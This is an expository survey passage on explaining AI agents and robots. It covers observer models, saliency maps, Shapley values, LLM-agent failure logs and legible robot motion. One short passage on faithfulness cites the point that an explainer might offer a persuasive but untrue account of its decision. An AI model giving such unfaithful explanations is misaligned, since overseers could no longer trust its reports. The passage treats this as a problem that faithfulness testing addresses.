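All this assumes that the robot has the observer's model. Chakraborti and colleagues state this assumption in their 2017 paper, and they also assume that the model is in the same format as the robot's and that the human can plan as well as the robot. The first assumption held in the map experiments because the researchers had drawn the participants' maps, but a robot in an office has no such access to a stranger's model.

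*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes several ways to relax the assumption. The robot can mark the parts of the observer's model that it is unsure of and look for one explanation that works in every possible case. At the fork, two uncertain facts give four possible observers (four facts would give 16), and lighting up the doorway works for all of them. An explanation that covers everyone shows some people things they already know, which matters little with one lit doorway but a good deal with thirty. The robot can instead ask questions to narrow down the possibilities, or learn from feedback which explanations people accept.

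*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the user's question into a constraint on the planner, which requires no model of the observer. If the passer-by selects the short corridor on a screen, the robot works out its best plan using that corridor. It can then show this plan, with a cost of 47, beside its original plan, with a cost of 41. This answers the person's question. But the totals don't show how the robot arrived at 47, so someone who doubts its estimate of the risk has no reason to change their mind.

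Two difficulties remain even if the robot has identified exactly which facts the observer lacks. People can't always work out what follows from a correct model, and Sreedharan and colleagues say that researchers are still far from modeling those limits. People may also disagree about values. An observer who thinks a bump from a slow robot is harmless might give the doorway a penalty of only 10, and the short corridor would then have the lower total, 32 to 39. Planning researchers can treat preferences as another part of the model to correct, but the observer may not be the one who needs correcting. The most useful display would then probably show how heavily the robot weighs collisions, so that the office manager could change the setting.

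### How to tell whether an explanation worked

Langley and colleagues propose to judge explanations by people's ratings, by their trust and by how well they can predict the agent in new situations. The transparency experiments add task performance. For the delivery robot, the tests might look like this:

| Measure | Possible test | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the agent's next act | Show people a new fork and ask which way the robot will go | People can learn a pattern without learning the reason |
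| Calibrated trust | Compare how often people rely on the robot when it is right and when it is wrong | A robot that never errs in the test can't reveal overtrust |
| Task performance | Count delays and near misses in the corridors | A gain may come from some other part of the display |
| Satisfaction | Ask people to rate the explanation | People can like explanations that don't help them |

These measures often give conflicting results. Winikoff's participants did not consistently prefer the contrastive explanations that led to higher trust. Winikoff also cites an experiment on self-driving cars in which contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding but made them better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. Asking people whether they could predict the route, as Sakai and colleagues did, measures their confidence in a prediction rather than its accuracy.

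Trust is the easiest measure to misread because it can rise while people's judgements get worse. A supervisor might review 100 of the robot's decisions, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong. Without explanations, the supervisor accepts 60 of the right decisions and 10 of the wrong ones, making 80 correct judgements. With explanations, the supervisor accepts 68 of the right decisions and 28 of the wrong ones. Acceptance has risen from 70 to 96, but correct judgements have fallen to 70. A survey would show more trust even though the office had become less safe. Winikoff reasonably treats higher trust as a good result because both systems in the experiment were trustworthy, but the same explanations might have raised trust in a bad system just as much.

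Faithfulness needs a separate test because all four measures assess people, who can't see what caused the decision. If the robot's display lit up the doorway when the real cause was a misclassified coat stand, observers might still be satisfied, trust the robot and predict its behavior correctly on most days. Miller points out that an explainer may aim to persuade, in which case a less likely but more convincing explanation could work better than the true cause.

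The explanation has to be tested on the agent itself, and rerunning the decision, as Johnson's Debrief does, would be enough. If the doorway's cost drops from 25 to zero, the short corridor costs 22 and the long one 41, so the robot should take the short one. It should switch as soon as the doorway's cost falls below 19. If it still takes the long corridor, the lit doorway was not the reason for its choice.

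Testing an explanation matters most when it comes from something other than the agent's decision process. Miller recommends giving agents a second, simpler model of their own decisions, used only to explain them, and accepts that this model may only be approximate. Such a model could produce clear and well-chosen explanations, but each would be a hypothesis about the agent until someone tested it.

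## How does explaining an agent differ from explaining a prediction?

Researchers have many methods for explaining a system from the outside, but they designed most of them for models that make one prediction at a time. A bank's model might estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, and an explanation would show how much the applicant's income or past debts raised or lowered the estimate. Researchers have tried the same methods on agents, since a policy also turns an input into an output, but the results have been mixed.

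### One output or a whole run

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, describe a predictive model as a fixed mapping:

y = f(x)

The model receives an input x and returns an output y, and an explanation concerns that one pair. An agent produces a trajectory:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, ..., s_T)

Here s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action it takes, o is what it observes afterwards and T is the last step. Whether the agent succeeds depends on the whole series.

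An agent's actions change its later inputs. The bank's decision on one applicant has little effect on the next application, but when the delivery robot turns into the long corridor, it stops seeing the busy doorway, and what it observes from then on depends on that turn. An explanation based only on the robot's current camera image would leave out why it is in that corridor.

An agent's reasons also include its goal and the futures it expects. The camera image shows neither the delivery the robot has to make nor the collision it might have at the doorway. If the parcel were for a different room, the robot could see the same image and turn the other way. An engineer can add the goal to the input x, and then each single choice is a mapping from input to output. But the input still doesn't include the expected collision, because that is a consequence of the action.

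Errors also compound. If a robot had a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error at each step, it would complete a 100-step delivery only about 37% of the time. Real agents recover from many errors, but a run can still fail long after the mistake that caused the failure. Suppose the robot misjudges its position at step 10 and gets stuck at a locked door at step 60. An explanation of step 60 alone would show that the robot's choice made sense given where it thought it was, but would miss the mistake at step 10.

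Finally, there is more than one thing to explain about an agent. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts over 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. Another survey that Saulières describes has a category for explanations of the learning process. An agent's plans also need explaining.

| What needs explaining | A question about the delivery robot |
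|---|---|
| An action | Why did it turn into the long corridor? |
| A plan or sequence | Why did it visit the third floor before the second? |
| The policy | Does it avoid all crowds, or only the one at this doorway? |
| The training | Which experiences taught it to avoid crowds? |

The office manager could understand today's detour perfectly and still not know what the robot will do at the canteen.

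### Saliency maps for game players

A saliency map for an image classifier highlights the parts of a photograph that most affect the label. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to neural networks that play Atari games from screen images. The networks were tiny by current standards, but the method is easy to follow and its problems also apply to larger networks.

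Each agent had an "actor", which scored the possible moves, and a "critic", which estimated the future reward. To make a map, the researchers took these steps:

1. Run the network on the current frame and record its outputs.
2. Blur a small patch of the frame, so that the position of a ball there, for example, becomes uncertain.
3. Run the network again and measure how much its outputs change.
4. Repeat this for patches across the whole frame, and colour each one by the size of the change, in blue for the actor and red for the critic.

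For the actor, the saliency of a patch is half the sum of the squared changes in the scores:

S = ½ ‖scores for the original frame − scores for the blurred frame‖²

If blurring the ball lowers the score for "left" from 3 to 1 and doesn't change the other scores, the ball's saliency is ½ × 2² = 2. If blurring a brick lowers the same score from 3 to 2.8, the brick's saliency is 0.02. The researchers used a blur because a grey square would add new edges that the network might respond to.

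The saliency maps changed the researchers' minds about how one agent played Pong, a simple tennis game. The agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But while the agent was setting up the shot, the map showed high saliency on its own paddle and very little on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise routine that exploited a predictable opponent.

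Greydanus and colleagues found stronger evidence in a test where they knew the right answer. They trained agents to copy an expert player, and added a few pixels to the top of the screen that showed the expert's most likely move. Control agents had random pixels in the same place and had to learn from the game itself. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games they tried.

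They then showed 31 students videos of both kinds of agent playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. After watching the plain videos, 35.5% of the students said that the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 58.1% said so after watching the same videos with saliency maps. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing might account for some of the increase. However, students who changed their answer generally gave the highlighted pixels as the reason, so the maps probably caused most of it.

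### What people read into the maps

The hint pixels raised only the question of whether the agent used a certain part of the screen. The story about Pong goes further and describes a strategy. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how often researchers had checked such stories. In 11 of the 90 papers it surveyed, it found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of that behaviour, and only three of the 46 had further evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

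Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of the games they could edit. They changed the state of the game, for example by moving a wall, and let the game draw a normal screen. Blurring a patch, by contrast, produces a screen the game would never show.

In Breakout, players can score quickly by opening a tunnel through the wall. A saliency map with a bright patch on the tunnel suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If it has, the bright patch should move with the tunnel. But the saliency on the tunnel weakened when the researchers shifted the wall to the left and strengthened when they shifted it to the right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together didn't preserve the pattern either. The agent's response depended heavily on the tunnel's position, so it had not learned a general idea of a tunnel.

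The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. To test whether the agent used the score to work out where it was in a familiar sequence, the researchers froze the score, ran it backwards, kept resetting it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same course in every case. Changes in reward correlated only weakly with changes in saliency, between 0.04 and 0.27. The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but gave little idea of how.

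Tests did not support the last explanation, that the Amidar agent watched for nearby enemies. Enemies had seemed to become more salient as they approached, but over 1,000 frames there was no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the saliency hardly changed.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent and forming hypotheses, which researchers then need to test with experiments. This seems right. Their study shows that a convincing interpretation of a map can be wrong, and that few researchers had checked. It does not refute the earlier interpretations of particular agents, because it tested only one agent per game, with a different design from those of Greydanus and colleagues. It also does not undermine the test with hint pixels.

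The delivery robot could mislead people in the same way. A bright patch on the doorway could mean that the robot avoids crowds, avoids doors, or uses the door frame as a landmark. An engineer could test the first reading by clearing the crowd and leaving the door as it was.

### Sharing out the credit

Testing one patch at a time can also miss patches that matter, because the others may make up for the loss of any one. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a 100-member parliament where a vote needs a majority. Parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. If all three vote in favour, removing any one of them changes nothing, because the other two still have a majority. A method that removes one party at a time would therefore give none of them any credit. Similarly, if an agent has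 two cameras on the same crowd, covering either one would make no difference.

Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoid this by considering every possible group. In the parliament, any two parties can pass a vote and no party can do so alone, so each has a value of one third, however many seats it has. The general formula for a participant *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

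The sum covers every group C that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. Here n is the number of participants, |C| is the size of the group, and v(C) is the result the group achieves. The last bracket is the difference *i* makes by joining the group. The fraction in front weights the groups so that the total is the average difference *i* makes across all the orders in which the participants could join.

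To apply this to an agent, researchers treat the facts it observes as the participants and the chance of a particular action as the result. Suppose the delivery robot chooses its route partly at random and observes that the door is busy and its battery is low.

| What the robot knows | Chance of a detour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| The door is busy | 0.9 |
| The battery is low | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.7 |

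Learning about the door raises the chance by 0.4 whether the robot learns about it first (from 0.5 to 0.9) or second (from 0.3 to 0.7), so the door's Shapley value is +0.4. Learning about the battery lowers the chance by 0.2 in either order (from 0.5 to 0.3 or from 0.9 to 0.7), so the battery's value is −0.2. Together, the two values account for the whole change from 0.5 to 0.7.

The order makes no difference here, but it often does. If the chance with both facts were 0.9, the door would add 0.4 when it came first and 0.6 when it came second, for an average of +0.5. The battery would subtract 0.2 when it came first and nothing when it came second, for an average of −0.1.

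A designer could draw the original result as two bars, a long one pointing towards the detour and a short one pointing away from it. The bars would show which fact mattered more and in which direction, but not what the detour was meant to avoid. A robot trained to avoid collisions and a robot trained to avoid delays could produce identical bars. At a slow automatic door with nobody near it, only the robot trained to avoid delays would go round, and an observer could not tell from the bars which robot that was.

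### What exactly do the values explain?

Shapley values have a strong mathematical justification. They are the only way of sharing credit that meets four conditions:

- the shares add up to the total change;
- participants who always make the same difference get equal shares;
- a participant who never makes a difference gets nothing;
- if two games are combined, the shares combine in the same proportions.

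These conditions guarantee a consistent division of the credit. But they don't specify what it means for an agent not to know something or which result to divide up, and either choice can change the explanation.

For the first choice, Beechey and colleagues average the policy's behaviour over the situations the agent usually encounters that match the known facts. The main alternative fills in each missing fact independently of the known ones. This can create impossible situations, such as a crowd in a locked building, where the policy's response means little.

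The averaging method has its own drawback, since it can give credit to information the agent ignores. Beechey and colleagues describe a car that follows road signs, obeying the arrow on each sign but ignoring the distance. On its journey, the first sign points right and gives 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. Because the distance identifies the correct turn on this journey just as well as the arrow does, each gets a value of +0.25 for the right turn. If the researchers assume instead that the car turns at random whenever it can't see the arrow, the arrow gets +0.5 and the distance gets 0. An engineer who saw only the first pair of numbers might wrongly conclude that the car was using the distances.

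Beechey and colleagues distinguish between dividing up credit for an agent's behaviour, for the outcome of that behaviour and for a prediction of the outcome. At the first junction, left and right lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the sign gets credit for the car's turn but none for the length of its journey. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The car loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for arriving, so from there it can expect 9 points if it reads the sign and 4 if it turns at random. Credit for the 5-point difference is divided between the sign's arrow and its distance.

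Confusing outcomes with predictions has caused mistakes. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) found that some earlier researchers had applied Shapley values to an agent's estimate of its future reward, which doesn't explain how well the agent performs or why it acts as it does. In their noughts and crosses example, a perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted reward is zero whatever is on the board. Every square therefore gets a Shapley value of zero, including those with the two opposing marks that force the player to block. When Beechey and colleagues explained the outcome instead, those two marks got the most credit, because a player who couldn't see them might fail to block and lose.

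Calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical. Even a four-by-four version of the puzzle game Minesweeper has 16 squares, which form 65,536 possible groups, and about 175,000 situations. Beechey and colleagues describe this as roughly the limit for exact calculation. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train a neural network to estimate the values. They had to adapt the shortcuts that work for predictive models because an agent's outcomes build up over many decisions, its policy can change while it learns, and the available data may come from agents that behaved differently. *ReShap* (2026) extends the approach to settings with many actions.

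Shapley values are also poor at summarising a whole policy. Beechey and colleagues proved that the behaviour values always average to zero over everything the agent encounters. The values measure departures from the agent's usual behaviour, and these cancel out. For the delivery robot, busy doors raise the chance of a detour and quiet doors lower it by the same amount overall.

Beechey and colleagues warn that the values don't reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning, and that people can easily read too much into them. In their own 2023 paper, they mistakenly swapped the contributions of two features in a taxi game and then discussed the wrong ones. They recommend user studies, which this line of work still needs. The small games show that the values have a precise meaning, but not that seeing them helps anyone make better decisions.

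### Explaining failures in software agents

Chaduvula and colleagues compare both kinds of explanation. For predictions, they trained two models to sort online job postings into IT jobs and others, and calculated how much each word affected the result. They then altered the postings slightly and checked whether the words stayed in the same order of importance. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, a simple word-based model scored 0.86 and a small neural network scored 0.61. The paper's summary gives the higher figure, which measures the stability of explanations for a text classifier and is not evidence about agents.

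The agent experiments used two sets of tasks. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent handles 50 customer-service requests by calling software tools to search for, change or cancel flights. In AssistantBench, an agent tries to answer 33 questions by browsing the web. The agents ran on o4-mini and GPT-4.1, OpenAI models from 2025 that are now far behind the best, so current agents may fail less often or in other ways.

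Another language model, GPT-5, checked the log of each run for six kinds of problem. These included choosing the wrong tool, departing from the plan and losing track of the state of the task, for example by relying on a booking detail that was no longer correct. GPT-5 did not see the official result of the run, although a log can contain strong hints about it.

In the airline tasks, GPT-5 found state-tracking errors in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, making them 2.7 times as common in failures. The success rate was 73.5% for runs without such an error and 37.5% for runs with one, a drop of 36 percentage points. The paper's summary gives the relative drop, 49%, which a reader could easily mistake for percentage points.

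These figures come from only 50 runs. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but another table in the paper counts 22 failures and 28 successes. With six kinds of problem and so few runs, one strong association could also be partly due to chance. The web tasks did not show the same pattern. GPT-5 found state-tracking errors in 45% of failures and in one of the two successes. Wrong tool choices stood out instead, appearing in 48% of failures and neither success, but two successes are too few to support much of a conclusion.

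Even if the airline result is reliable, it is a correlation. A complicated request might make an agent more likely both to lose track and to fail. To show that the tracking error caused the failure, someone would have to correct the error partway through the run and let the agent continue.

The reliance on GPT-5 is another weakness. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's judgements are subjective, and report no comparison with human labels. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which leading language models were unreliable at diagnosing agents' failures from their logs. Developers can use GPT-5's findings as leads because they can check each one against the log, but the percentages are only as accurate as GPT-5's judgements.

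Chaduvula and colleagues then turned each airline run into six yes-or-no answers, one for each kind of problem, and trained a simple model to predict success from them. Straying from the user's intent had the highest Shapley value (0.47), followed by state-tracking errors and incorrect tool use (both 0.42). The method gave a reasonable overview of what separated successful runs from failed ones but couldn't show where a particular run had gone wrong.

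Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that methods for explaining predictions can't reliably diagnose an agent's failures. Their argument is sound but incomplete. A list of important inputs contains no sequence of events, but they never applied these methods to an agent's individual choices, so their experiment doesn't show how badly the methods would explain those choices. A fairer test would be to plant a known error in a run and compare how quickly developers find it with each kind of explanation.

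### What still works

Much of the work on explaining predictive models also applies to agents. For example, a method that scores inputs can help explain a single action, as long as the explanation also shows which other actions were available and what the agent had in memory.

The basic technique of changing something and running the system again also works for agents. Saliency maps, Shapley values and Johnson's Debrief all rely on it. For an agent, the experimenter usually needs to change the situation itself and follow the consequences for many steps. That requires a simulator or a way to restart the run, and several reruns if the agent acts partly at random. The results can also help show people what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

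Stability checks are still worthwhile, but passing one doesn't show that a saliency map is faithful to the agent's decisions. In Amidar, the saliency of the score stayed almost the same while the agent's play got worse.

Researchers also explain predictive models by training a simpler model to imitate them, and many have done this for agents. Saulières lists 34 such works, half of which use a decision tree, an easily drawn series of branching yes-or-no questions. Errors also compound with this method. A tree that matches the policy on 99% of steps will, if its mistakes are independent, disagree with it at least once in about 63% of 100-step runs. After that, the tree may lead the robot into corridors the policy would never have entered, where nobody has checked whether the two agree.

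## Can a robot's movement show what it intends?

Saliency maps and Shapley values need a screen and time to study it. A passer-by has neither, but can see the robot move. People read goals into movement, as they did with the animated triangles in Heider and Simmel's experiment, so a designer can try to make a robot's movement convey its actual goal.

Suppose the delivery robot crosses a lobby towards one of two doors in the far wall. If it drives straight at the left door, an observer can't tell at first which door it is heading for. If it swings out to the left before turning in, its goal is clear sooner, but the path is longer and looks odd to anyone who already knew the goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities of movement. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the goal from the first part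 of the movement. Predictability is how well the movement matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Predictable movement is also legible when only one goal makes sense, but not in the lobby, where there are two possible goals. Roboticists had often assumed that predictable movement would always be legible.

### A model of the observer

To plan a legible path, the robot needs a model of how people infer goals. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, started from a finding in psychology that people expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently. A cost function C, such as distance travelled, measures efficiency. The model treats costlier paths as possible but exponentially less likely:

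P(path) ∝ exp(−C(path))

The most predictable path is therefore the cheapest one. To infer a goal, the observer reasons in the other direction. After seeing the first part of a path, the observer gives a goal G this probability:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−(cost so far + best remaining cost to G)) / exp(−best total cost to G)

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The fraction compares the best trip to G that includes the observed part with the best trip to G from the start. It equals 1 if the robot has wasted nothing on the way to G, and each unit of waste multiplies it by about 0.37. (An exact version would add up every way of finishing the trip. Dragan and Srinivasa use only the cheapest way, an approximation that suits simple cost functions.)

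The robot starts at (0, 0) in the lobby, with doors at (−3, 4) and (3, 4), each 5 metres away. Paths are compared by their length in metres, and shorter paths are better. At first, both doors seem equally likely to be its destination.

If the robot drives one metre straight towards the left door, it has 4 metres to go to that door and 4.82 to the right door. The whole trip would be 5 metres to the left door, which is no longer than the direct route, and 5.82 metres to the right door, which is 0.82 metres longer. The two fractions are 1 and 0.44, so the probability of the left door is 1 / 1.44, or about 0.69.

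If the robot drives one metre directly left instead, it has 4.47 metres to go to the left door and 5.66 to the right one. The full trips would be 5.47 and 6.66 metres, so the fractions are 0.62 and 0.19, and the probability of the left door is now about 0.77. Going sideways lengthens the trip to either door, but it adds much more to the trip to the right one. To reach the left door this way, the robot travels about 5.47 metres instead of 5.

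| Distance travelled | Probability of the left door, straight path | Probability of the left door, sideways start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 2 metres | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 3 metres | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 4 metres | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The detour helps for about two metres and then falls slightly behind. Whether it is worth making depends on how much early information matters, so the legibility score gives early moments more weight:

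legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A common choice for the weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. If the robot travels at a steady one metre per second and the probability is sampled once a second, the straight path scores about 0.83 and the detour about 0.87. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) still uses this score, with path length as the cost and the same weights.

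### From a score to a path

A planner can search for a legible path as follows:

1. Start with the cheapest path, stored as a series of points.
2. Work out how a small shift of each point would change the legibility score.
3. Shift the points in the direction that raises the score, while keeping the path smooth.
4. If the path now costs more than a set limit, β, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat until the score stops improving.

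Exaggeration is a standard principle of animation, but in Dragan and Srinivasa's work it emerged from the search without being programmed. Its extent depended on the scene. When the two goals were closer together, the path curved more. With three goals in a row, the straight path was the most legible way to reach the middle one, since any curve would have pointed to a neighbour. Near an obstacle, the planner sometimes moved the robot closer to it than people would expect, because that made it clearer which of the two goals the robot was heading for.

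The limit in step 4 is needed because the observer model ignores the cost so far, which is the same for every goal and so cancels out when the observer compares them. The model also has no option for "neither" or "the robot is broken". If the delivery robot drove 7 metres past the left door, the formula would still give that door a probability of over 0.99. With Dragan and Srinivasa's squared-speed cost function, a wider curve always raises the score, so without a limit the path would keep growing.

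Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, called the region within the limit a "trust region". In their fuller 2014 account, they tested seven values of the limit, β, on 297 people, who watched slow videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off. To the researchers' surprise, it did not fall significantly even at 320. But at that highest limit people tended either to guess at once or wait until the end, so the researchers ran another study in which 90 people saw only the first half of a path. People were more confident and more accurate at 40 than at 0 or 320, and those who saw the widest curve were more likely to think that the dot was heading for neither goal.

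### The original experiment

The main test of the theory used 432 people recruited online and three "characters" reaching for one of two nearby objects. The characters were a simulated dot, a two-armed robot named HERB and a human whose head was out of the frame so that gaze couldn't reveal the target. Each character had two paths, one scoring higher on predictability and the other on legibility. HERB's two paths had similar legibility scores, 0.63 and 0.67.

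To measure predictability, the researchers told one group the goal and asked them to imagine and draw the path they expected. These people then watched both paths and rated how well each matched, from 1 to 7. The predictable path averaged 0.8 points more. The difference appeared for the dot and the human but not for HERB. (The printed p-value for the human, 0.28, would not be significant and is probably a misprint.)

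The researchers measured legibility by asking other people to stop a slowed-down video as soon as they knew the robot's goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers scored more the earlier they came. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference was statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicted, but the type of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

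One reason may be that people expect different paths from the same robot. The planner had assumed that everyone expected a straight reach from HERB, but when the researchers asked five more people what path they expected, they got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it came from the side. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above.

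Legible movement is meant to help people work beside a robot, but studies that use online videos don't test this. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested it in a physical task shared by a person and a robot. The results suggested that legible and predictable movement improved performance, trust and comfort.

### Movement that shows more than a goal

Animators have long used movement to prepare an audience for what comes next, a technique they call anticipation. A character might crouch before jumping, for example. Roboticists have borrowed the technique to make a robot's actions easier to understand, usually by designing each movement by hand. A delivery robot might turn its front wheels before it sets off. That movement shows only what the robot will do, but other movements can show why it has stopped or how sure it is.

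*Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) looks at robots that can't finish a task, such as lifting a cup that is too heavy. If the arm reaches for the cup and stops, an observer may think the robot has crashed. The paper's method makes the robot act out an attempt. The hand stays where it got stuck, and the elbow, shoulder and base copy the movement the hand would have made. When the robot can't lift the cup, its elbow rises while its hand keeps hold of the cup.

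The planner scores the movement of each body part like this:

similarity = ‖v₁‖ × ‖v₂‖ × (cos θ)ᵏ

Here v₁ is the body part's movement, v₂ is the movement the hand would have made, and θ is the angle between them. A higher k gives direction more weight relative to size. With k = 3, the value used in the final tests, an elbow that moves 10 centimetres straight up scores more than twice as much as one that moves 12 centimetres at 45 degrees. The planner searches for a smooth, collision-free movement with the highest total, and finds one within half a second if the base stays still.

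The researchers also tried making the arm copy the joint positions it would have reached in a successful lift. This was closer to what the robot would really have done, but it lowered the elbow, which hardly looked like lifting. The clearest movement was one the robot would never have made during the task.

In the main study, 120 people each watched one of five failed tasks. Half saw acted attempts, and half saw the robot repeat the failing movement, the standard method at the time. With acted attempts, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% for the repeated failures. People also ranked possible causes of the failure, including a crash and waiting for permission. The average rank of the true cause improved from 3.02 with repeated failures to 1.98 with acted attempts. An average rank of 1 was hardly possible because one option was that the robot was too weak, which looks the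 same as a cup that is too heavy.

An acted attempt is closer to an explanation than a legible path is, because it shows a cause. But it works only when something blocks the hand. A robot that can't see or grip the cup has no equivalent movement. The method also uses only where the hand got stuck and where it was meant to reach, so a heavy cup and a cup glued to the table would produce the same movement.

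### Can a robot look unsure?

Robots are often uncertain about what they see, and a robot that moves the same way however uncertain it is will look more confident than it should. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) divides the movement of a robot's hand into two parts, one towards or away from the target and one around it. Movement towards the target shows commitment to the task, and movement around it shows that the robot is gathering information. The study combined these with pauses and small tilts or shivers to create four behaviours. The hand always faced the target, so the study didn't test looking away.

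Fifty-five people watched animations of all four and chose a description for each:

| Intended state | Movement | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A direct approach with one pause | 47 |
| Curious | An approach with two pauses and shifts to the side | 29 |
| Hesitant | A slow approach with five pauses and three retreats | 34 |
| Fearful | Four pauses, one abrupt retreat and a shiver | 38 |

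Guessing among the six options would have given about nine correct answers for each behaviour. But people saw the four animations together, and all four intended labels were among the options, so they could have worked out some answers by elimination. The most common mistakes were calling the curious robot hesitant (13 people) and the hesitant robot fearful (14).

Bector and colleagues then changed one feature at a time, and 13 of the 20 changes made a behaviour look clearly more or less intense. More retreats made the robot look more hesitant to 54 people and less hesitant to one. Shorter pauses made it look more confident, by 46 people to 2.

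These results show that people can recognise hesitation in a robot arm, but not that a hesitant arm is uncertain. Designers set every movement by hand, without using any measure of the robot's uncertainty. Linking movement to such a measure is still future work. The labels could also mislead people. If a poor camera image made the robot look "fearful" of a cup, someone might conclude that the cup was dangerous.

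### Shared control

People with limited use of their hands sometimes steer a robot arm with a joystick while software predicts which object they want and helps them reach it. If the arm takes the shortest path to one of two objects that are close together, the user can't tell that the software has predicted correctly and keeps steering. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses legible movement to show the user which object the software has predicted.

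Scoring a whole path in advance doesn't work here, because the user may change direction at any moment. Their system scores individual actions instead, 30 times a second. It compares how likely a user would be to take an action if they wanted the guessed object and if they wanted the most easily confused alternative:

legibility of an action = log P(action | guessed goal) − log P(action | most confusable other goal)

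The robot then picks the action with the best combination of legibility and progress towards the object. A weight sets how much legibility counts.

In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets. The program paused halfway and asked which target the robot had predicted they wanted. With ordinary assistance, 54% of answers were right, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With medium and high legibility, 96% and 99% were right. Most participants in those conditions believed the robot had predicted correctly, so the results don't show how well people would spot a wrong prediction.

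Fifteen other people used a real robot arm with two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their steering effort by 27% but made the task 12% slower (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). That is probably a good trade-off for someone who finds a joystick tiring. In the simulation, some people found the highest legibility setting too assertive, and participants rated the collaboration no higher on average than at the medium setting.

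Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when the system is confident in a wrong guess. In principle, legible movement should let the user see the mistake early. But the system also takes more control from the user as its confidence grows, so the user might have to work against the arm to correct it.

### Adjustable legibility and plans

If maximum legibility can be too much, a designer needs a way to choose how legible a robot's motion should be. One option is to limit detours. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct method. Shi and colleagues generated a wide range of curved paths and ranked them from most ambiguous to most legible. They then used the ranked paths to train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, as many image generators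 do. The trained model can produce a path for any requested rank, and a second model turns that path into robot actions.

The paths changed smoothly as the requested rank rose, and at the highest rank they matched those of an earlier system that produced only highly legible movement. Unlike the formula in the lobby example, the one used to rank these paths depended on how close the robot was to each goal, not on how efficient its path had been. All the tests took place in simulation, with formulas in place of human observers, and nobody has yet shown that people would perceive the same ranking.

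The idea of legibility also applies to agents that choose a sequence of tasks. A household robot that fills the kettle first might be making tea or coffee, but if it fetches the coffee beans first, the goal is clear and the plan need not take any longer. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, score how well a series of observed actions fits each goal:

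R = cost of the best plan for the goal / cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions

Suppose making tea and making coffee each take five equally weighted steps. Fetching the beans gives coffee a score of 5/5, or 1, and tea a score of 5/6, or 0.83, because it would add an unnecessary sixth step to making tea. Filling the kettle gives both a score of 1. The planner converts these scores into probabilities and searches for a plan whose early steps favour the true goal.

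Persiani and Hellström found that more legible plans were usually less efficient, and that some kinds of task allowed much more legibility than others. They also point out that the robot must judge its plan by what the observer believes about the robot, which may be wrong. For example, an observer who thinks the robot needs beans for tea as well as coffee can't tell which it intends to make by seeing it fetch beans.

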